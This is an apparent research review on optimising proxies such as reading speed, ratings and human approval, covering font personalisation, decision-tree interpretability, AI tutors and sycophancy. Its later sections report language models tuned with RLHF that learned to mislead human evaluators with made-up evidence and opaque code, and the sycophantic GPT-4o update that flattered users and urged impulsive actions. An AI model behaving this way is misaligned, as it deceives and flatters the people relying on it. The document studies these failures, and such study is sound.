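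People may also answer strategically to steer the search. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020), participants did this and generally reached higher scores than standard Bayesian optimisation. Steering can help when people know what the search should find, but their answers are then no longer plain measurements of each option. A reader of the app who dislikes long lines could deliberately underrate them, and the search would move towards what that reader likes, whether or not it aids comprehension.

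### Biased averages from adaptive tests

Even when people don't change, the average scores in a search's records can mislead, because earlier results determine which options get more tests. Suppose each test of a layout is either 10 words per minute too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. The makers test it once and test it again only if the first result was high. Half the time, they stop with an error of −10. Otherwise, the average of the two tests is either 10 too high or exactly right. The expected error is

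½ × (−10) + ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 0 = −2.5

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains this asymmetry. Lucky options get more tests, which bring their averages back towards the truth, while unlucky options keep their low scores. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for the bias of an option's average score:

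bias = −Cov(average score, number of tests) / expected number of tests

In the example, the covariance is 3.75 and the expected number of tests is 1.5, which again gives −2.5.

Shin and colleagues show that two other habits push averages upwards, namely choosing the option with the highest average, as in the winner's curse, and stopping when the results look good. If a reader has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and the makers stop at the first correct answer, the average estimate of that chance is 69%. A search that combines all three habits can produce averages that are too high or too low.

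Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the downward bias for upper-confidence-bound rules that treat each option separately. The bias is most serious when several options are tied for best, and it shrinks very slowly relative to the standard error as the number of tests grows. For two equally good options and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their approximation gives a bias of about 0.13 standard errors after 1,000 tests and 0.10 after a million. More exploration reduces this bias but increases regret.

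A bias of this size would be a minor problem for the app's makers. A Gaussian process's predictions are also free of it if the prior and the noise setting are right, for the same reason that shrinkage avoids the winner's curse. The makers mainly need to avoid reporting raw averages from the search as if they came from an ordinary experiment. A fresh test would remove the bias, as it would the winner's curse, provided that they fix the number of readers in advance.

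### Do small searches fail less badly?

A search with 25 tests and a few sliders seems to apply much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning on a language model, so it is reasonable to expect fewer extreme failures. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and none of the work cited here has tested it.

The best argument for it is that a rare, badly overrated option is harder to miss in a small space. On the slider, the worst possible comprehension score is −0.44, and the makers could look at 21 evenly spaced layouts in an afternoon. A language model can produce far more outputs than anyone could read, and some may be like output C in Gans's example.

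Running only a few tests gives less protection against a smooth, consistent bias. The slider search needed only three tests to find a layout worse than an average random one. The search also optimises the proxy harder than the number of tests suggests, because the model uses each result to predict the results at nearby positions. Without noise, the fastest of three random positions would average 0.85 on the proxy and 0.45 on the target. Bayesian optimisation reached almost 1 on the proxy and 0.39 on the target after three tests.

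The argument also weakens as the space grows. Twenty sliders with ten positions each allow 10²⁰ layouts, too many for anyone to inspect. Kayal and colleagues mention choosing prompts for language models as a use for their method. Even a search over a few hundred prompts has this problem, because each prompt can lead to countless outputs and people would see only a few of them before choosing.

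## Speed as the signal: fonts and model explanations tuned to individual people

Several research teams have built something close to the invented reading app. They changed the look of a text, timed people reading it and searched for the version that each person read fastest. Another team timed people working through machine-learning models to find the model that was easiest to follow. All these teams used time as a proxy for understanding. Most people gave only a few measurements per option, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers handled noise.

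### AdaptiFont

Kadner, Keller and Rothkopf (2021) used Bayesian optimisation in *AdaptiFont* to design new fonts for people as they read. They started with 25 classic fonts, such as Garamond and Helvetica, and computed three basic letter images that are enough to rebuild all of them when added together in different amounts. Three numbers therefore describe a font, and changing them gradually turns one font into another. One number mostly controls the serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters. The other two stretch the letters upwards or sideways.

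Eleven German speakers with an average age of 24 took part at home. Each read 95 texts of about 100 words from a children's encyclopedia, with instructions to read attentively and as fast as possible. After ten random fonts, the search used the speeds so far to choose each new font. It optimised only for speed, measured in words per minute. Readers who couldn't make out a font pressed a key to get another one, and the search recorded a speed of zero for the font they skipped. This happened eight or nine times per reader.

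The experiment had two checks against skimming. Readers saw a category, such as animals, before each text, and pressed a key whenever they came to a word in that category while reading. An average text contained three such words. At eleven random points, readers also answered a six-option question about the text they had just read. They then got feedback on their speed, detected words and answer, which encouraged them to take all three seriously.

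To find each reader's best fonts, Kadner and colleagues grouped similar fonts with similar reading speeds into clusters and compared the clusters' average speeds. Even for the reader with the weakest result, the data favoured a real difference between clusters by a factor of about 600 trillion. The researchers concluded that AdaptiFont had increased every participant's reading speed and that the best fonts differed between people.

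### No second test for the winning fonts

The clustering almost guarantees factors of that size, because speed was one of the four quantities that defined the clusters. Suppose someone reads 95 texts in a single font, and their speed varies by chance with a standard deviation of 50 words per minute. If we sort the results into thirds by speed, the fastest third will average 109 words per minute more than the slowest. The difference will be highly significant in a statistical test, although the font never changed. AdaptiFont's clusters also had to contain similar fonts, which weakens the effect. But speeds vary by tens of words per minute, while the numbers describing the fonts only run from 0 to 13, so speed would dominate the clustering unless the researchers rescaled it, which they don't mention doing.

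Kadner and colleagues could have settled the question by having each reader read new texts in both the winning font and an ordinary one, in random order, but they report no such test.

The AdaptiFont paper compared its fonts with ordinary ones, using data for the ordinary fonts from a preliminary study in which seven other people read tweets. Speeds were higher with AdaptiFont, but the two groups differed in readers, texts and tasks as well as fonts. Text length alone could affect the measured speed. If starting and stopping the timer adds one second, someone who reads at 265 words per minute will be measured at 254 on a 100-word text and 239 on a 40-word tweet. The AdaptiFont average also included fonts the search had tried and rejected, so it can't show what the optimisation added.

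In the preliminary study used as a baseline, each person read 250 tweets, five in each combination of five common typefaces, five sizes, and bold or regular type. Size affected reading speed for most of the seven readers. Typeface clearly affected it for only one, and for two others the data clearly favoured no effect.

Another weakness is the search's noise setting, which Kadner and colleagues set to 0.001 without explaining why. In common Gaussian-process software, this setting is the assumed noise variance. If the software first rescaled the speeds to a standard deviation of 1, the assumed noise was about 3% of that standard deviation. For a reader whose speeds have a standard deviation of 50 words per minute, that is 1.6 words per minute, or about a seventh of a second on a 100-word text. If the software used raw speeds, the assumed noise was smaller still. Either way, the model would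 have attributed changes in speed caused by a sneeze or an easy paragraph to the font.

Some of the results are harder to explain by luck. Different readers' best fonts were an average distance of 4.0 apart, while each reader's fastest and slowest fonts were 11.3 apart. The best fonts all fell in a region bounded by four ordinary typefaces, Rockwell, Myriad, Optima and News Gothic. So the search probably learned to avoid fonts that are hard to read. That is a weaker result than finding a special font for each person, and if anything it suggests that the readers' needs were similar.

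Pardo Virto (2023) described a similar search in *Font Ergonomics*, with 22 readers completing 100 trials each. The search produced font coordinates that designers can turn into typefaces, and these would need the same fresh test.

### Five fonts and a gap of a third

The best-known figures on personal fonts come from a much larger experiment that involved no search. In *Towards Individuated Reading Experiences*, Wallace, Bylinskii and colleagues (2022) recruited 500 people on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk and kept the data of 352. Each person read two short passages in each of five fonts: Times, Noto Sans, their own favourite and usually two random others. The researchers split every passage across two screens and timed each screen, which gave them four speeds per font.

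On average, people read at 314 words per minute in their fastest font and 232 in their slowest, a difference of 35%. Readability Matters' earlier summary, *Readability Researches Study the Impact of Fonts to Improve Reading Outcomes*, gives 313 and 238 for 386 readers.

Even if five fonts were identical, noise would make one appear fastest and another slowest. The highest and lowest of five independent normal draws differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average. If the noise in each font's average speed has a standard deviation of 32 words per minute, the expected gap is about 75, as in the earlier summary. A standard deviation of 35 gives the later gap of 82.

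Noise of that size is plausible. An average of four screens has noise of 35 words per minute if each screen has noise of 70. At the typical speed of 275 words per minute, an 80-word screen takes 17.5 seconds, so noise of 70 means finishing about 4 seconds early or 6 seconds late. Participants read at home, on different topics, and the clock stopped only when they clicked. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this method is rough and can introduce noise.

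They tried to limit the problem by discarding speeds below 100 or above 650 words per minute, along with other outliers. They also calculated *Cohen's d* for each reader, which is the difference between the fastest and slowest fonts' average speeds divided by the standard deviation of the single measurements. They call this a "rough sanity check" and conclude from it that fonts caused the differences. But they had already picked out the fastest and slowest fonts before comparing them. If all five fonts were identical and the four measurements of each had independent normal noise, the check would come out almost the same:

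| Cohen's d | Readers in the experiment | Expected with five identical fonts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | All but 1 of 352 | All but about 1 of 352 |
| Above 0.5 | 94% | 95% |
| Above 0.8 | 76% | 79% |

The last column doesn't depend on how large the noise is, because Cohen's d divides by it.

Other results from the experiment are also what we would expect if the fonts were all equally fast to read. Font had no significant effect on speed across all readers. People read fastest in their favourite font 20% of the time and slowest in it 20% of the time, which is chance with five fonts. When the researchers compared each reader's speeds in different fonts, 11 of the 16 fonts were faster in between 45% and 52% of their comparisons. Equally good fonts would also be faster about half the time, but Wallace and colleagues take this result as evidence that different fonts suit different people.

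Fonts may still make a difference. Among readers aged 35 and over, font had a small but significant effect on speed. Real personal differences could also account for part of the gap. Noise and real differences with standard deviations of 30 and 18 words per minute would together produce the observed gap of 82. Each reader's fastest font would then appear to be 41 words per minute faster than their average font, but its real advantage would be about 11. A simple check would have been to pick each reader's fastest font using the first of the two passages per font, then measure its lead on the second.

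Publicity has made the speed gain sound larger than it is. The University of Central Florida's release, *study shows personalized fonts speed up reading maintain comprehension*, describes a 35% increase from changing to a better-suited font, and Syed (2025), in *Wishing to read faster?*, repeats the number. But the 35% compares each reader's fastest font with their slowest, which few people would be using. People's fastest font was only 14% faster than their favourite, and some of that gain is luck, because picking the fastest result also picks up chance variation in the measurements.

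### Predicting a font for a new reader

FontMART, a system from some of the same researchers, gives a better estimate of what personal fonts can achieve. In *Personalized Font Recommendations* (2022), Cai, Wallace and colleagues measured how fast each of 252 people read in the same eight fonts. They then trained a model to rank the fonts for a reader from the reader's age, reading habits and familiarity with each font, and from measurements of the letters. To test it, they split the readers into 50 groups and made recommendations for each group with a model trained on the other 49, so a reader's own lucky results couldn't influence that reader's recommendation.

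People read 14.4 words per minute faster in the recommended font than in Georgia and 14.8 faster than in Arial, the two best fonts to give everyone. They read 25.6 words per minute faster than in their favourite font. These gains are much smaller than the average gap of 159 words per minute between each reader's fastest and slowest fonts. The gap between their favourite and fastest fonts, 71 words per minute, is a fairer comparison, and the model recovered about a third of it. The rest could be chance, or real differences in which fonts suit each reader's eyes that age and reading habits don't predict.

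The gap of 159 looks like mostly noise. People read about 160 words in each font, against about 340 in the five-font experiment. If noise averages out as people read more words, it should be nearly one and a half times as large here. If the earlier gap of 82 was all noise, that increase and the three extra fonts would raise it to about 145. If it came entirely from real differences between fonts, the extra fonts would raise it only to about 100. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different fonts and discarded data by different rules.

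Cai and colleagues took noise more seriously than the earlier studies. The better version of their model predicted only whether a font would come within 10% of the reader's best speed, not the speed itself. They chose this version and its threshold after trying alternatives, so the reported gain is probably a little too high. But Georgia and Arial were also the best defaults in the same data, which probably makes their speeds slightly too high and the gain over them too low. If each font's speed contains noise of about 56 words per minute, a difference averaged over 252 readers has a standard error of at most 5, so a gain of 14 is unlikely to be luck alone.

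In this experiment, 30% of people read fastest in their favourite font, more than the 12.5% expected by chance. This is puzzling because the favourite was on average no faster than a random font, and Wallace and colleagues had found that people's favourite and fastest fonts matched no more often than chance.

### Does the same font win twice?

If people have a personal best font, they should do best with it again when they repeat the test. *One Font Doesn't Fit All* (2023) reports one of the few experiments to check this. Ninety-four American children, from kindergarten to eighth grade, saw words for about a tenth of a second and decided whether each named an animal. The words appeared in six versions of one typeface, which differed in letter width and letter spacing. The children completed three blocks of trials, and the researchers identified each child's best version in each block by accuracy,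 using speed to break ties.

For 58% of the children, the same version was best in at least two of the three blocks. If all six versions were equally good, this would happen by chance for 44% of children. The difference is statistically significant, so some children probably had a version that suited them. The worst version was not similarly consistent across blocks. The results did not carry over to a second task, in which the children read passages, but each child saw only two of the six versions there.

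The headline gains in accuracy are less convincing. In the word task, children scored 80.5% with their best version and 62.1% with their worst. But each child saw only about 30 or 45 words per version, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 17 to 21 points even if all six versions were equally good. In the passage task, the scores were 86.9% and 65.6%, with three questions per version. If a child had a 76% chance of answering each question correctly in either version, the average gap between the better and worse scores would be about 26 points. Both estimates would be somewhat lower if we allowed for differences in ability, but the font would still account for little of the observed gaps.

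More controlled measurements also suggest that legible fonts differ little on average. In 2026, *Assessment of newly designed fonts for visual accessibility* reported that five fonts all had average maximum reading speeds within one word per minute of 142 under normal viewing conditions. Averages can hide personal differences that cancel out, but the evidence for large ones is weak. An adult who switches from a good default font to a personally chosen one might gain 10 or 15 words per minute, but nobody has yet shown a gain of a third on fresh texts.

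### Choosing decision trees by response time

Researchers who want people to understand a machine-learning model face a similar measurement problem. A *decision tree* makes a prediction from the answers to a series of questions, such as whether a mushroom smells. Many trees can be about equally accurate, but some are much easier to follow. To pick an easy one, developers usually rely on something a computer can count, such as the number of questions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) used people's responses instead.

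They gave participants a tree and the details of a case, and timed how long they took to work out what the tree would predict. A tree's score for a case was

score = maximum time allowed − average response time

or zero if the average exceeded the maximum. They averaged this over a sample of cases. The score doesn't include whether the answers were right, so fast guessing could raise it. Participants all answered more than 85% of the questions correctly, which makes guessing an unlikely explanation here.

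Lage and colleagues first generated 500 accurate trees for each of two datasets, one about whether mushrooms are edible and one about people's incomes. They then used Bayesian optimisation to choose ten trees, one at a time, for people to try. Nine machine-learning researchers answered eight questions about each mushroom tree, and seven did the same for the income trees. Over the ten rounds, response times fell to about the same level as for trees with the best computed scores. With so few people, the differences were not statistically significant.

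Practice could also have shortened the times, since everyone saw the trees in the same order. To check, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times, and the average time fell by only about 2 seconds. A test on one person is weak evidence, but the trees themselves provide stronger evidence. The mushroom search moved towards trees with the fewest questions and the shortest paths, and the income search towards trees that used the fewest features. A computer calculated these properties and the search didn't use them, so practice can't explain why they improved. The response times must have contained some information about which trees were simpler.

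An earlier attempt on Mechanical Turk had failed. Different people had to test each tree, because it would have been hard to call the same workers back every time the search chose a new one. One tree had an average response time of 31.6 seconds from 33 people, and another, with longer paths, had 30.9 seconds from 24 people, with standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds. The second tree had the higher median, at 30.3 seconds against 26.9. A full search with samples of this size would have cost around $1,000 and still wouldn't have distinguished such trees. Using the same few people throughout removed the differences between slow and fast workers from the comparison.

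### A rough measure of the right thing

Lage and colleagues also used a simulation to test whether a precise measurement of the wrong quantity is better than a rough measurement of the right one. They took four computed measures of simplicity: the average length of a path through the tree, the average number of different features on a path, the total number of nodes and the total number of features used. They treated one as the true goal, found the best model by that measure, and checked how it ranked on each of the other three, calculated from 1,000 cases. It sometimes ranked very low, so a developer who optimised the wrong measure could miss the best model.

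They then calculated the right measure on only a few cases, as if people had no time to examine more. The best model now usually ranked much nearer the top, both for decision trees on three datasets and for neural networks on a fourth, though the neural networks needed more cases. The small sample added noise but avoided the wrong measure's bias, which differed between models.

The simulation makes the rough measurement look a little too good. Its only noise came from the choice of cases, but real people also hesitate, get tired and make mistakes. The total number of nodes in a decision tree doesn't depend on the cases, so for that measure even a small sample gives the exact answer.

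Lage and colleagues chose response time as a stand-in because they had no specific use for the trees in mind. A hospital might want a tree that helps doctors notice wrong predictions, and the tree doctors follow fastest may not be the best for that. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors preferred longer trees. They suggest replacing response time with a task-specific measure, such as how well people detect errors, and testing it on the people who will use the model.

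### Comprehension in the speed experiments

The font studies generally report that people read faster without understanding less, but they tested comprehension much less thoroughly than speed. Kadner and colleagues give no scores for either of AdaptiFont's checks. The degrees of freedom in their analysis imply that the readers' best clusters contained 86 texts in total, or about eight per reader. Each reader got 11 questions spread at random over 95 texts, so only about ten questions across all eleven readers would have concerned those 86 texts. So few questions could reveal a collapse in comprehension but not a moderate decline. The word-detection task produced more data, but someone can spot the word "fox" without following the paragraph. Kadner and colleagues list comprehension among the goals that future versions could optimise instead of speed.

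In the five-font experiment, the median reader answered 90% of the questions correctly, and font had no significant effect on the answers. But the passages were at an eighth-grade level and nearly all the readers had finished high school, as *One Font Doesn't Fit All* points out, so most scores were close to the maximum. The researchers had also excluded people who got fewer than about two thirds of the answers right, and this may have removed those who skimmed most. Their statistical model tested whether particular fonts, such as Times, changed comprehension across readers. A person's fastest font could be any of the five, so the test could miss a drop in comprehension when people read in their own fastest font.

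FontMART has the same limitations. Cai and colleagues say its gains come with minimal impact on comprehension, and support this by noting that they removed readers with low scores. They acknowledge that harder passages might reveal a trade-off between speed and comprehension.

Single comprehension scores are also unstable. In *Influence of letter shape on readers’ emotional experience*, people read eight texts in different typefaces. Reading times depended mostly on the reader, while comprehension scores varied far more between texts than between people. Finding each person's best font by comprehension would therefore require many more texts than finding it by speed.

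*Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading* (2026) examined layout changes beyond the font. It compared each passage's reading speed with the same reader's average over four passages, which removes the difference between fast and slow readers. Decorative elements had no significant effect on comprehension, but the experiment had only three questions per passage.

The clearest conflict between speed and comprehension comes from captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) compared four ways of showing text in an augmented-reality display, from very little text at a time to several lines. Showing less text at once made people read faster but understand less. Karaoke-style highlighting of each word improved both speed and comprehension. A designer who looked only at speed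 would have had reason to show less text at once, which would have reduced comprehension.

The same researchers also multiplied speed by comprehension to get a single score, and karaoke-style captions scored highest. This measure is safer than speed alone, but it can still rise when comprehension falls. Someone who reads 200 words per minute and understands 80% scores 160, while someone who reads 300 and understands 60% scores 180.

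The evidence on fonts supports a small gain in reading speed, but the effect on comprehension is largely unknown. In *Simulation-based Optimization for Augmented Reading*, Bai, Zhao and Oulasvirta (2026) propose searching for better layouts with simulated readers that have limited attention, memory and time. Designers could test thousands of layouts on a simulated reader and optimise its comprehension directly. But its score would be another proxy, so they would still have to test how well real people understand text in the winning layout.

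## Ratings that rise without better answers or more learning

A rating records an impression, which depends on how much time the rater had and what they already knew. A reader who gives a layout five stars has not checked whether they understood the page, and often couldn't, because noticing a misunderstanding takes the knowledge the text was supposed to supply.

Makers usually deal with unreliable raters by recruiting more of them. That removes errors that raters make independently, but not errors they share, such as taking a confident tone for a sign of accuracy. If two raters' errors about the same option have a correlation of ρ, the average of *N* ratings is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

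N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between raters' errors (ρ) is 0.2, averaging a hundred ratings reduces error only as much as averaging 4.8 independent ones, and averaging a million only as much as 5. The remaining error is a shared bias, and a search can raise the average rating just by finding options that sound confident.

### Trusted explanations and missed errors

Lage and colleagues timed people working out what a decision tree would predict. This task is artificial because users normally want to make their own decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from such tasks carry over to real decisions, and whether people's stated trust and preference predict how well they decide.

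Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, it explained its judgement with four photographs of similar meals, and for the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the first online experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision from its explanation. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with each of the two kinds of explanation in turn.

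| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Artificial task: people preferring it | 62% | 38% |
| Artificial task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real decisions: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decisions: people preferring it | 37% | 63% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

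A designer relying on the artificial task would have picked the photographs. After making real decisions, people preferred the ingredients, but a designer who followed that preference would have left users catching fewer of the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People can't do the artificial task without studying the explanations, so they prefer the kind that takes less effort to read. When making real decisions, they can skip the explanation and follow the AI, and an ingredient list that looks like hard work may make the AI seem competent. The experiments didn't test this directly.

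People were only slightly less accurate overall with the ingredients they preferred, because the AI was usually right. The figures in the table imply that they were correct about 73% of the time with ingredients and 74% with photographs. If people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong stayed the same with a better AI, photographs would lose their advantage once the AI made fewer than about one mistake in six decisions.

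Stated trust and accuracy did rise together in one comparison. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and were also more accurate (74% against 68%). Without any AI, people were right 46% of the time.

To find out why people preferred one explanation, Buçinca and colleagues had 11 other people, mostly graduate students, make the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the artificial task. The researchers believe that thinking aloud made the participants study the explanations more closely. If so, a standard method for investigating preferences can change them, though these 11 people may also differ from the online crowd workers.

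### Felt learning and tested learning

Teaching has a similar problem, because universities often ask students how much they learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues compared students' own estimates with their test scores in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split 149 students into two groups. Each group had one lecture and one active class, with the topics swapped between groups.

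All students received the same handouts and worked solutions. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups, while in the lecture the instructor solved it straight away. Afterwards, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test. The test's author had seen the learning objectives but not the teaching materials.

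Students felt they had learned less in the active class than in the lecture, by 0.56 standard deviations, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. If scores are roughly normal, the average student from the active class would have beaten about two thirds of the lecture students. A department choosing teaching methods by these ratings would have chosen the lecture.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the gap partly to *fluency*, or how smoothly a lesson seems to flow. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed, and all but one found the lecture easier to follow and more enjoyable. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and once the analysis included that rating, the type of class no longer predicted how much they felt they had learned. This evidence is limited because students gave both ratings on the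 same survey, and a general good mood could have raised both. They also cite a laboratory study in which people watched either a smooth or a halting lecturer for five minutes. Those who saw the smooth lecturer expected to remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

Survey data also support this. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. The students weren't randomly assigned to classes, so the courses may have differed in other ways.

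Active classes don't always feel worse. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 146 medical students. The active session raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and students' sense of how much they had learned by 0.56. These students discussed each question for only a minute or two and had worked in teams during their first year, so they may have struggled less than the physics students.

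Even here, the ratings didn't show who had benefited. Among students with above-median grades from the previous year, the active session raised felt learning by 0.48 standard deviations but test scores by only 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Students with lower grades made most of the gain in test scores, but their felt learning rose by a similar amount to that of the higher-grade group.

### Practising with an AI tutor

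Marks on practice problems can mislead when students have help, even though they seem more objective than feelings. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

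One group used GPT Base, which was similar to ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning. A control group had no AI. All the students later took an exam without help.

| Group | Practice grades compared with control | Exam grades compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

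The practice grades measured what a student could do with GPT-4, while the exam measured what the student could do alone. Bastani and colleagues say students used GPT Base as a crutch. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm, but *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, notes that they produced no gain on the exam either. A school judging the tools by practice grades would have rightly preferred GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but wrongly expected both to beat practice without AI.

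The students misjudged their own learning, so asking them wouldn't have corrected the mistake. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, reports that students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and that those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that even high achievers were too optimistic.

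The trial appeared in a scientific journal in 2025. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a paper from April 2026, likewise reports that people do worse on their own after having AI help, and that they give up sooner. But a well-designed tutor can improve both learning and ratings. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes an experiment with fewer than 200 undergraduates, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class and felt more engaged and motivated.

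How students use a model may matter more than how capable it is. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4. Both tools in the Turkish trial used GPT-4, but only one lowered exam grades.

### Models trained on approval

When developers tune a language model on people's approval, it may learn to produce answers that look right. Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimisation used a model in place of human raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

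The researchers tuned one language model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They tuned a second language model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

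Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Tuning barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their outputs more often:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before tuning | Wrong outputs accepted after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
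| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, people's judgements of the tuned model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The raters did make an effort, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the original model's.

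The tuned story models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The tuned programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so people had to rely on their own few tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test the evaluator tried.

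The programming results are also evidence that people made the same errors. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program was correct, but 0.63 with one another's. If two people agreed only because both were detecting correctness, the correlation between their judgements would be about 0.49², or 0.24. Much of their agreement must have come from features that made a program look right or wrong to both.

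A later check of the code weakens the conclusion that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models hadn't seen the stories at all. Under these conditions, the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

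Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. This time they supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain, and the newer model or the reasoning seems to have prevented the fall.

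Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human raters or retrain the programming model, though they found that the software had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems. The original human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. But the story experiments are best read as showing what happens when a reward contains almost no information about correctness. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that feedback from users has already had this effect in commercial products.

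### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known commercial case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

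The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It gives no figures for the effect of the thumbs data alone.

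The update also did well in tests before its release. The small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had just added thumbs data to the training, so any bias in those ratings towards agreeable answers could have inflated both the reward and the test result. A larger trial would have had the same bias, even with all the 500 million people who, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, used ChatGPT each week.

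Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let testers' concerns block a release even when user trials look good.

Sycophancy remains measurable in newer models from other companies. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these as exceptions to the general pattern. Users can seldom check an answer on these subjects and may badly want a particular one. The figures don't show whether training on ratings caused the behaviour.

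### What a better interface can fix

Some faults in ratings come from the interface people have to use to give them. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), written up in 2022, compared six interfaces using data from 360 people. Each person used one interface to guide a Bayesian optimisation. Half adjusted a program that summarised news articles, and half adjusted the colours of photographs.

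The interfaces were:

- a slider for rating one option at a time
- a choice between two options, with ties allowed
- a separate slider for each of several options
- a ranking of several options without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with ties and gaps, in which people placed the options along a scale from terrible to excellent.

Every interface also let people answer "I don't know". The options were quasi-random in the first four rounds, and the search chose them in later rounds. People could stop when they were satisfied or continue for up to 20 rounds.

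People with the single slider needed more rounds than those who compared two options or rated several side by side. Showing options together also reduces the effect of drift in people's standards. In the summary task, people who couldn't rank options as tied chose "I don't know" more often than those who could. A ranking that forbids ties can therefore make a judgement that two options are equally good look like a lack of knowledge.

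Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with gaps because it records how much better one option is than another. For photographs, it produced higher ratings and higher estimated preferences than the alternatives. For summaries, the paper's text reports a similar advantage, but its results table shows that choosing between two options produced higher estimated preferences. A higher score on one interface than on another may only mean that people use the two scales differently. Satisfaction with the final result didn't differ significantly between the ranking with gaps and the choice between two.

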